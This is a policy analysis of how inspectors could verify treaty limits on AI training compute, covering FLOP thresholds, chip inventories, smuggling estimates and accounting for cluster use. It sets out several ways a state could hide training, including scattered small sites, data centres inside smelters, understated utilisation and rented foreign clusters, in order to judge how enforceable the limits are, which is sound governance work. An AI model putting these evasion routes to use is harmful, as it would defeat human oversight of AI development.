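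Forethought's draft treaty gives no reason for choosing 10^27 FLOP. Changing the figure isn't on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently do it alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposals and finds the same ceiling in two others, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Both also require a licence above 10^25 FLOP. A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit everything above 10^25. All of these proposals are meant to prevent catastrophe, yet their prohibitions start at points up to a hundred times apart, which suggests that people know little about where the danger begins.

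### Chips, days and megawatts

The legal threshold determines how much equipment a violator needs. To finish in 100 days, a violator would need about 230 H100-equivalents for a run of 10^24 FLOP and about 230,000 for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

Electricity use rises in proportion. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling add to that. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt per chip. At that rate the smaller run needs 0.23 MW, which is within the range of ordinary commercial buildings, and the larger one needs 230 MW. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would need 0.32 MW and 320 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, so both runs would need less power with them.

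| Size of run (FLOP) | Role in the proposals | H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days | Power at 1 kW per chip | Time on all 700,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval begins (Scher and colleagues) | about 2 | 2 kW | 29 seconds |
| 10^24 | Prohibition begins (Scher and colleagues) | about 230 | 0.23 MW | 48 minutes |
| 10^25 | Prohibition begins (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licensing begins (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | about 2,300 | 2.3 MW | 8 hours |
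| 10^27 | Prohibition begins (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre); approval needed (Forethought) | about 230,000 | 230 MW | 33 days |

The thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP comes entirely from the limit each treaty sets. In terms of the size of run inspectors must find, a monopoly with a limit of 10^27 FLOP is as easy to police as a cap at the same level, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be as hard to police as MIRI's halt.

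A violator can use fewer chips by training for longer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably pick out data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A hidden site just below that size would pass 10^24 FLOP in two and a half days but would need more than six years to reach 10^27. Inspectors who could find nothing smaller would therefore have a good chance of enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, unless the violator had many such sites, but almost no chance of enforcing a limit of 10^24.

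A low limit also makes declared data centres harder to check. The New Carlisle site could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If inspectors could account for 99% of that, the remaining 1% would allow about a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP, or a tenth of one run of 10^27. Baker and colleagues point out that small shares of a data centre's work fall within the inspectors' margin of error.

### How low a limit can go

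Gaming computers set a practical lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors can be required to find. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 gaming graphics cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s. About 50 cards in one room, such as a gaming café or a university laboratory, would therefore exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Seven cards could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 100 days, and 700 could complete one of 10^24 in the same time if their owner could make them work together efficiently. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

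A critic might reasonably say that the 16-chip limit is already too strict. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, and models of that size have not caused a catastrophe. Even with algorithms ten times better, a group limited to 64 chips would need about 50 years to train such a model.

MIRI replies that the relevant comparison is the 10^24 FLOP limit in its draft, which is five hundred times lower than the computation used to train Grok 4. The limit is that low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs and because algorithms keep improving. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two years to reach it. MIRI says this would be longer than any training run so far and might give inspectors time to notice. With 64 chips, it would take six months.

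This reply depends on the case for 10^24, and it doesn't show that inspectors could enforce the limit. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulties below 100. A determined violator could therefore hide clusters across a wide range of sizes that owners must register. However, the rule is less severe than it looks, because owners above the limit may keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely once the chips are in a monitored facility.

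MIRI has since tightened its definition of a cluster. The original definition used computing power and the speed of the connections between chips. A violator could scatter chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and have them train one model over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one of the sites would see what looked like a lawful cluster, and its owner could deny any connection to the rest. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a new rule that requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s carry that much. Some chips have more memory relative to their computing power than an H100, so the new limit allows fewer of them at each unregistered site.

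MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the true figures may be quite different. We can be more confident that the change makes such training harder to hide, because every extra site needs people to set it up and maintain it, and any of them might report it.

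Spreading the chips across many small sites is also much less practical under a high legal threshold. Even with no loss of efficiency, a violator with 16 H100-equivalents at each site would need about 15 sites to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 100 days, and more than 14,000 sites to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in the same time.

### How better algorithms move the limit

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses an estimate of threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, and a task that needs 230 chips when a treaty enters into force would need about 26 two years later. Hardware also gets cheaper, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year.

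More recent estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, but takes it from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) scores models on a common capability scale and compares the scores with the models' release dates and training computation. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, with results ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on the method. For models that had the best algorithms when they were released, the central estimate is ninefold.

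The following table applies these rates to two tasks, one that today needs 230 H100-equivalents for 100 days and one that needs 230,000 for the same period.

| Improvement per year | 230 chips after two years | 230,000 chips after two years | Years until the smaller task needs only 16 chips | Years until the larger task needs only 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 58 | 58,000 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
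| 3 times | 26 | 26,000 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 6 times | 6 | 6,400 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 9 times | 3 | 2,900 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The last two columns show when each task would fit into a cluster that owners need not register under MIRI's draft, or into a site barely large enough for satellites to find reliably. A high threshold therefore only delays the problem of small clusters. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. If it falls sixfold each year, that point would arrive in less than four years.

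Six years is a long time to extrapolate, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the run. An earlier estimate put the improvement over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7 times a year. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade could be as little as twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year. This suggests that small runs may benefit less than frontier runs, but MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger, so the result is only weak evidence about runs of that size.

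*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If progress comes mainly from such jumps, a yearly average is a poor guide for a treaty. Progress might slow for years, and then a new method might make the limit obsolete within months. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about such sudden advances because inspectors would get little warning.

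Whether the limit has to fall as algorithms improve depends on its purpose. If a monopoly is only meant to keep the joint laboratory ahead of everyone else, the limit can stay where it is, or even rise, as long as the laboratory's own runs grow fast enough. Forethought's draft is also meant to keep other developers from automating AI research, and a model's ability to automate research doesn't depend on the joint laboratory's lead. So its limit has to fall, as does a cap in a coexistence design.

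Lowering the threshold in the treaty is easier than finding the smaller training runs it would then cover. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China agree to it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a method of enforcement stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden chips to reach that point before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites does.

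A monopoly design cannot restrict research on algorithms as much as the MIRI draft does, since the joint laboratory exists partly to do that research. The laboratory could keep its methods secret, but if they leaked, outsiders could suddenly do more with the chips they already had. In a coexistence design, competing laboratories would all look for better algorithms.

### What a count of operations leaves out

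Despite these difficulties, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training computation is currently the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide which developers have additional duties.

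Errors in a threshold based on training computation do less harm when the threshold triggers scrutiny than when it triggers prohibition. If a regulator examines a harmless model because its training run was large, the developer loses some time and money. A prohibition based on training computation alone blocks the harmless model altogether, and it leaves a dangerous model lawful if its training run was small enough. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found 166 experts divided on what role training computation should play.

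Better data can make a model more capable without more computation. Post-training is another gap in a limit on computation because, as MIRI acknowledges, the relation between computation and capability is less clear there than in the main training run. A violator who starts from a downloaded model avoids most of the training computation. Reaching MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would take only about 23 H100-equivalents running for 100 days. A developer could also divide the work into several rounds, each below the limit, unless the treaty counted the rounds together.

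Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, can pass on part of the large model's ability in a run far below the limit. This is a problem for the monopoly in Forethought's draft, because states in good standing can buy access to some of the joint laboratory's models and could train their own on the answers. The laboratory could watch for customers who collect answers on a large scale, but inspectors who looked only at the size of training runs would see nothing unlawful.

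Inference is the hardest of these to bring under a training limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that using more computation to run a model can improve its output, for instance by letting it work on a problem for longer before it answers. A state with 200,000 H100-equivalents could train a model just below the limit and then use all its chips to get better results from it. Both a total ban and a run-size cap would allow this, though an ownership cap would restrict it.

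## Counting AI chips and looking for hidden data centres

A violator would need about 230 H100-equivalents to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or about 230,000 to reach 10^27. If inspectors knew where every AI chip in the world was, they could rule out a secret cluster of either size without examining any software. To get close to that, they would compare what owners declare with what manufacturers have made and sold, then search for any chips unaccounted for.

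### Declarations and sales records

Under the MIRI draft, anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must report it to their own government, which shares the reports with international inspectors. A few declarations would cover most of the world's chips, because Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, so everyone else owned nearly 6 million, enough for 25 simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

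A declaration gives inspectors a list to check, and an owner who leaves a large cluster off it is in breach before training anything. But a violator will omit the chips it means to misuse, or list chips it has already moved elsewhere.

Declarations also need a common unit. In the first quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s, a slower chip it designed to sell in China under American export rules. Epoch AI counts them as about 21,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Another measure can give a different ratio, so a treaty would have to fix the conversion for every model of chip.

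Sales records are the main check on declarations. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They expect that even a secret government programme bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records, so companies would not have to open all their accounts.

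Outsiders can already estimate past AI chip sales from public information. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and approximate chip prices to estimate how many chips of each model the company has sold. It checks these estimates against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that sales of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, had reached 4 million by October 2025. The estimates are still imprecise: for most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

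Inspectors with access to the invoices would do much better, at least for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are harder to count because Epoch AI has no revenue figures from which to model the company's sales, and it describes its ranges for Huawei's unit numbers as "relatively unprincipled". Yet Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Public production figures are therefore least reliable for China, the country that American inspectors would most want to check.

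Inspectors could also check chip counts against the materials used to make the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how many advanced silicon wafers AI chip designers use, along with the packaging that joins the parts of a chip and the high-bandwidth memory attached to it. A manufacturer hiding 100,000 finished chips would also have to hide the wafers, packaging and memory that went into them. However, the wafer and packaging figures cover only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so inspectors would need separate records from Chinese factories.

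### Following new chips to their sites

Only a few factories make AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it leaves, accompany large shipments and count the chips again on arrival. They would then know where every chip made after the agreement was supposed to be.

Inspectors would have little room for mistakes. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If inspectors lost track of eleven days of Broadcom's shipments, the missing chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days.

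Chips can also disappear between sale and installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming that chips take three months to enter service. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings. Inspectors who counted only working data centres would have missed enough chips for 17 training runs of 10^27 FLOP each.

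Outside estimates of a company's AI chips can be far from its own records. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* ("The balance doesn't add up", 2026) relays a Guardian investigation, based on internal documents, which found that Microsoft had 2.2 million AI chips in service, half of what experts had forecast. International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026) adds that, according to Microsoft sources, the total had barely changed in a year. Construction delays or poor forecasts could explain the difference, but an inspector who trusted the forecasts would have looked for about 2 million chips that might never have existed.

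Once chips reach a declared site, inspectors need to know that they stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares two ways of doing this. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting sites, counting the chips and installing security cameras. Alternatively, the chips could report their location by replying to servers around the world. A signal takes time to travel, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another device reply in its place. Scher and colleagues add that today's chips would need new firmware (the built-in software that controls them), which owners could choose not to install.

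### Random samples and scrapped chips

Inspectors can't check 20 million chips one by one, but they can detect a badly wrong declaration by checking a random sample. Suppose a state has moved 230,000 chips out of a declared stock of 20 million. An inspector who picks serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing after about 260 checks. If the state has moved only 230 chips, the inspector needs about 260,000 checks for the same chance. Sampling is therefore a practical way to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but not a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

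These figures assume that inspectors can ask for any chip at any site. Checking a few sites thoroughly takes less work, but it is unreliable when the missing chips are all from one site. If one of 100 declared data centres is empty, inspectors who visit ten have only a 10% chance of finding out. The state might also move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, unless the inspectors freeze all transfers or visit several sites on the same day. Inspectors cannot find undeclared chips by sampling declared ones, however large the sample.

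A state can also declare that its old chips have worn out and then keep using them somewhere else. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its count because the stock is growing so quickly that they hardly affect the total, but they matter more to inspectors. Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s, the model before the H100, in 2022. By Epoch AI's measure, they have the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. If a state somehow collected all of them after their owners had written them off, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 105 days.

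Many more AI chips will soon be retired. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. Experts disagree about how long AI chips last, but most estimate a few years. Inspectors would have to watch retired chips being destroyed or collect the remains. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

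### The chip balance

Inspectors can combine these counts in one equation:

unaccounted = produced − retired − seen

"Produced" is the number of chips manufacturers have ever made, "retired" is the number inspectors accept as destroyed, and "seen" is the number inspectors have found at declared sites, directly or by sampling. Under a monopoly design, the chips seen include those of the joint laboratory, so the laboratory must also open its inventory to inspectors.

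Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small-scale example of how the equation works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. If none had been retired, about 50,000 were unaccounted for. Some or all of these may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows that none did. Inspectors can use the balance to find out that chips are missing, but not where they are or whether anyone has broken a rule.

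The result also depends on small errors in very large numbers. If the errors in the three counts are independent, some will partly cancel, and the error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares:

error in unaccounted = √(error in produced² + error in retired² + error in seen²)

Errors that all push the result in the same direction add up, which can make the total error much larger than if they were independent. For the 2.7 million H100s and H200s sold in 2024, Epoch AI gives a separate range for each quarter. If sales in all four quarters were at the top of their ranges, the total would be about 460,000 higher. If the quarterly errors were independent, the corresponding margin would be about 230,000. They are probably not independent, because the same assumptions about prices go into each quarter's estimate.

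This example uses the world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumes that inspectors have much better records than Epoch AI's. The error margins are invented, but optimistic.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20,000,000 | ± 200,000 (1%) |
| Retired | 1,000,000 | ± 100,000 (10%) |
| Seen | 18,800,000 | ± 94,000 (0.5%) |
| Unaccounted | 200,000 | ± 243,000 if errors are independent, ± 394,000 if they all add up |

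One per cent of the stock is unaccounted for, but with independent errors the true number of missing chips could be anything from zero to about 440,000. Inspectors couldn't tell whether the records were slightly inaccurate or a state had hidden enough chips for nearly two frontier training runs.

The number of prohibited training runs that the missing 200,000 chips could complete depends on the legal threshold. In 100 days they could complete more than 860 runs of 10^24 FLOP, but a single run of 10^27 FLOP would take them 116 days. An error of 1% matters more as the stock grows. With a stock of 10 million, it would be 100,000 chips, less than half of what a run of 10^27 FLOP needs to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that manufacturers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions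 have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues throughout 2026, the stock will be about 53 million at the end of the year, and 1% of it could complete two runs of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

An agreement should therefore state the permitted discrepancy as a number of chips, not a percentage. If inspectors want to detect a quarter of a 10^27 FLOP run, which allows for measurement errors and violations split between sites, they have to notice when about 58,000 chips are missing. That is 0.3% of a stock of 20 million chips, or 0.1% of a stock of 53 million. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, even a full run needs only 230 chips, or about one in 87,000 of the smaller stock. No plausible set of sales records is that accurate, so MIRI's halt would have to rely on finding the clusters.

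### How many chips have been smuggled

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions by ordering chips through companies in other countries. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. If one owner had all these chips in a single cluster, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 35 days.

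Epoch AI arrives at this figure in two ways. It starts by counting the chips that court documents and press investigations describe as leaving lawful supply chains, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of these come from two cases, Megaspeed and a group of Supermicro employees whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a central estimate of 530,000.

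It also estimates the total from the Chinese side of the trade, by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and gets 700,000 chips. The published estimate combines the two figures, with more weight on the court and press evidence.

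The most uncertain number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. It bases the figure partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. Without adjusting for false allegations, 280,000 detected chips would imply 350,000 smuggled chips in total at a detection rate of 80%, and 2.8 million at 10%.

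Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed much of their method for counting dealers. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

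The smuggled chips might not be hidden from treaty inspectors, since selling them is legal within China and a Chinese government that had signed an agreement might declare them. The estimates are more useful for showing how poorly sales records can track where chips end up. A supplier may have an accurate record of its sale to a company in Singapore without knowing that the chips have gone elsewhere. Visits made for another purpose may also miss smuggling. Nvidia sent staff to check that one broker's $120 million order had been installed properly because the order was so large, and the chips still appear in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases.

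A treaty could do better than export controls, since inspectors would count chips at their destination as well as at the point of sale. But inspectors would also face governments, which can protect smugglers and forge customs documents, whereas most known smuggling cases involve private companies and individuals.

### Searching for undeclared sites

If the count leaves a worrying number of chips unaccounted for, inspectors have to look for where they might be in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on the chip count and searching for secret data centres only as a supplement. A hidden site may be hard to find, and better methods of training across several locations will let a violator divide one large site into many small ones, but the chips will still have to come from a few factories.

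The search works best for large sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually occupies a large building with its own electrical substation, and gives off enough heat to show up in infrared satellite images. Clusters of several hundred thousand chips use as much electricity as a small city and need large transmission lines. A state could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues point out that satellites would detect the digging, and they doubt that any large data centre runs on buried lines today.

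A data centre would be better hidden in a building that already has a reason to use that much power. An aluminium smelter has similar transmission lines, so a data centre inside one might not attract attention. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every smelter and desalination plant with high power use, where they could easily recognise rows of servers and cooling equipment. This works only if the agreement lets inspectors in and they have a complete list of such plants. A site with its own generators would not appear in grid records, though it would still need fuel and give off heat.

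Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors. The table below lists these ratings alongside how long each cluster would take to reach 10^24 FLOP using 8-bit arithmetic, and the deadline their draft sets for authorities to register the cluster.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Satellites and aircraft | Power records | Sales records | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline |
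|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, the deadlines closely match the training times, so authorities should register most clusters before those clusters could break the limit on their own. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, every training time would be a thousand times longer. Even a cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than three years, so inspectors could spend the first months on the largest sites with little risk.

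Below 1,000 chips, the search depends almost entirely on sales records and people, such as informants. The rating for sales records seems too high for such small clusters. Scher and colleagues consider the same records only somewhat useful to a country's own authorities at 100 chips or fewer, even though those authorities would see all the records, while foreign inspectors might see only samples.

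The ratings are judgements, not probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate how likely inspectors are to find a particular site. Epoch AI's 25% can't be used either, because it covers smuggling discovered at any time, often long after the chips have arrived, whereas inspectors have to find a data centre before it finishes training. Combining methods improves the chance of finding a site, but by less if the methods tend to fail together. Suppose satellites, power records and sales records each have a 50% chance of exposing a site. If the chances are independent, at least one method will succeed 88% of the time. If the site is inside a smelter, satellites and power records are likely to fail for the same reason. If those two always succeed or fail together, the combined chance falls to 75%.

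Public data are a poor starting point for finding hidden data centres in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese AI clusters, which uses Epoch AI's figures, as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see advanced AI as a strategic asset. They want states to start gathering intelligence on one another's clusters before an agreement takes effect. Old satellite images could be especially valuable, since they may show a site under construction before its owner had any reason to hide it.

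### Whether inspectors need to find the old chips

An agreement could avoid much of this work by tracking only new chips. The stock is growing so fast that existing chips will soon be a small share of it. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will make up 38% of the stock at the end of 2026 and 15% a year later. Some of those chips will also break down. Tracking new chips is much easier politically, because it can be a condition of sale and doesn't require inspectors to search anyone's existing property.

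Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Those 20 million chips could complete 86 runs of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, however many new chips manufacturers add. They also would not rely on owners to come forward voluntarily, because some would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They argue that, with current technology, inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can check its use.

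Their argument is convincing for a total ban. Everyone outside the joint laboratory has to stay below the limit, so a state that secretly trained at 10^27 FLOP on old chips would overtake every state that had complied. The problem doesn't go away with time, because better algorithms let the same chips train more capable models each year. A run-size cap has the same weakness if it stays fixed. The violator may even need fewer hidden chips, since it can train lawfully up to the cap and has to hide only the excess. An ownership cap depends most directly on counting the old stock, because inspectors can't add up an owner's chips if some are missing from the records.

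A reporting rule can start with new chips and large sites because lawful runs keep growing. If competing laboratories openly train at 10^28 FLOP in a few years, a state that hides a 10^27 FLOP run on its old chips gains little. To gain a lead, it would need very large numbers of the newest chips, which inspectors would be tracking from the factory. Owners also have less reason to hide their old chips, since declaring them doesn't stop anyone from training. At the start, though, old chips would still be capable of a frontier run and inspectors would not yet have found them, so the first reports would give rivals only partial assurance.

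The old chips could also be a lower priority under a monopoly meant only to keep the joint laboratory ahead, as long as the laboratory's own training runs kept growing.

### Owners and users

A complete inventory would show inspectors who owns each chip, but often not who is using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models don't own the chips they train on. OpenAI, for example, rents its computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A cap that counted only the chips a developer owns would therefore barely limit OpenAI.

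Export controls have run into the same problem. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers use over the internet, because American rules generally allowed this at the time. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train on advanced Nvidia chips without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule depends on who uses the computing power, so a data centre outside China may need a licence even if no Chinese company owns its chips.

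Under a ban or a cap, inspectors would need to know who is using AI chips as well as where the chips are. A state could declare every chip on its territory, pass every count and still break the agreement by renting a cluster abroad. The rented chips would be at a declared site in another country, so inspectors would find none missing. To detect the breach, they would need each large cloud company to identify its customers and its chips, and to report when a different customer takes over a cluster. They would also have to watch for a single customer renting from several companies under different names.

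## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors who know where a cluster is and who rents it still have to find out what its chips did. If the site is supposed to only serve customers, they need to check whether anyone also trained a frontier model there. If training is allowed there, they need to know how large the runs were. In both cases they can start by working out how much computing the chips could have done and subtracting what the operator can account for.

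### Accounting for a year of computation

Take a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A year has 8,760 hours, so the site has 876 million chip-hours available. Inspectors multiply these by the speed they expect the chips to reach in practice. At half of peak, that is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, or about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for the year. The operator declares its jobs, stating which chips each one used and for how long, and inspectors subtract the jobs they can confirm:

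unexplained = chips × hours × peak speed × expected utilisation − confirmed work

Suppose they can confirm 95%.

| Quantity | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Available in a year | 876 million | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Confirmed | 832 million | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Unexplained | 44 million | 8 × 10^25 |
| Needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP | 560,000 | 10^24 |
| Needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP | 560 million | 10^27 |

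The unexplained 5% would be enough for 80 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, but it would cover only 8% of one run of 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors would need an error below about 0.06% to rule out even one run of 10^24 FLOP by accounting alone.

Ordinary breakdowns could use up that margin. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that Meta had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3. At that rate, the site would have about 48 interruptions a day. If each one idled an eight-chip server for four hours, the site would lose about 560,000 chip-hours a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about that many, so inspectors would have to confirm practically every breakdown.

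Utilisation is a larger source of error. An operator can assign every chip-hour to a declared job and still have time for undeclared work if the declared jobs can run faster than it says. If it claims 40% of peak performance when 50% is possible, a fifth of the year is left over, enough for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To catch this, inspectors have to calculate how fast each job should run on that particular cluster. Baker and colleagues list this calculation as an unsolved research problem.

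Remainders also add up across sites. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five per cent of that is 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Coordinating one training run across many sites that were also doing other work would be difficult, but inspectors who judged each site separately would find nothing alarming.

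### Invoices and public products

Cloud companies already record who rents their chips and for how long, for billing. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these records to be enough to enforce the moratorium in MAGIC. This is reasonable for most customers, because anyone who rented less than 560 million H100 chip-hours cannot have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP on them at half of peak speed, and the company can tell this from the invoice alone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also relays a finding that providers' existing data cover the main indicators needed for monitoring.

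But an invoice shows the size of a rental, not its purpose. A customer with enough chips to serve millions of users also has enough to train a large model. Electricity bills wouldn't settle the question, since Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation or financial modelling. The records also come from the company under inspection. Some companies, such as Google, both rent out chips and train frontier models. A government could also order any company on its territory to falsify its books. Existing records can therefore help an honest cloud company police its customers, but one state can't rely on them to verify that another is complying.

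Inspectors can't learn much from a laboratory's public products either, because the laboratory can keep its strongest models for internal use and sell only weaker ones. A released model is only a lower bound on what its developer has trained, and a laboratory that releases nothing new may still have exceeded the limit.

### Security features inside the chips

AI chips could keep the record themselves. With secure boot, a chip starts only software with an approved digital signature. With attestation, it uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of what it is running. Nvidia already offers Confidential Computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. Together, these features could let a chip prove facts about its work without revealing the code or data. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin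 of error of any method.

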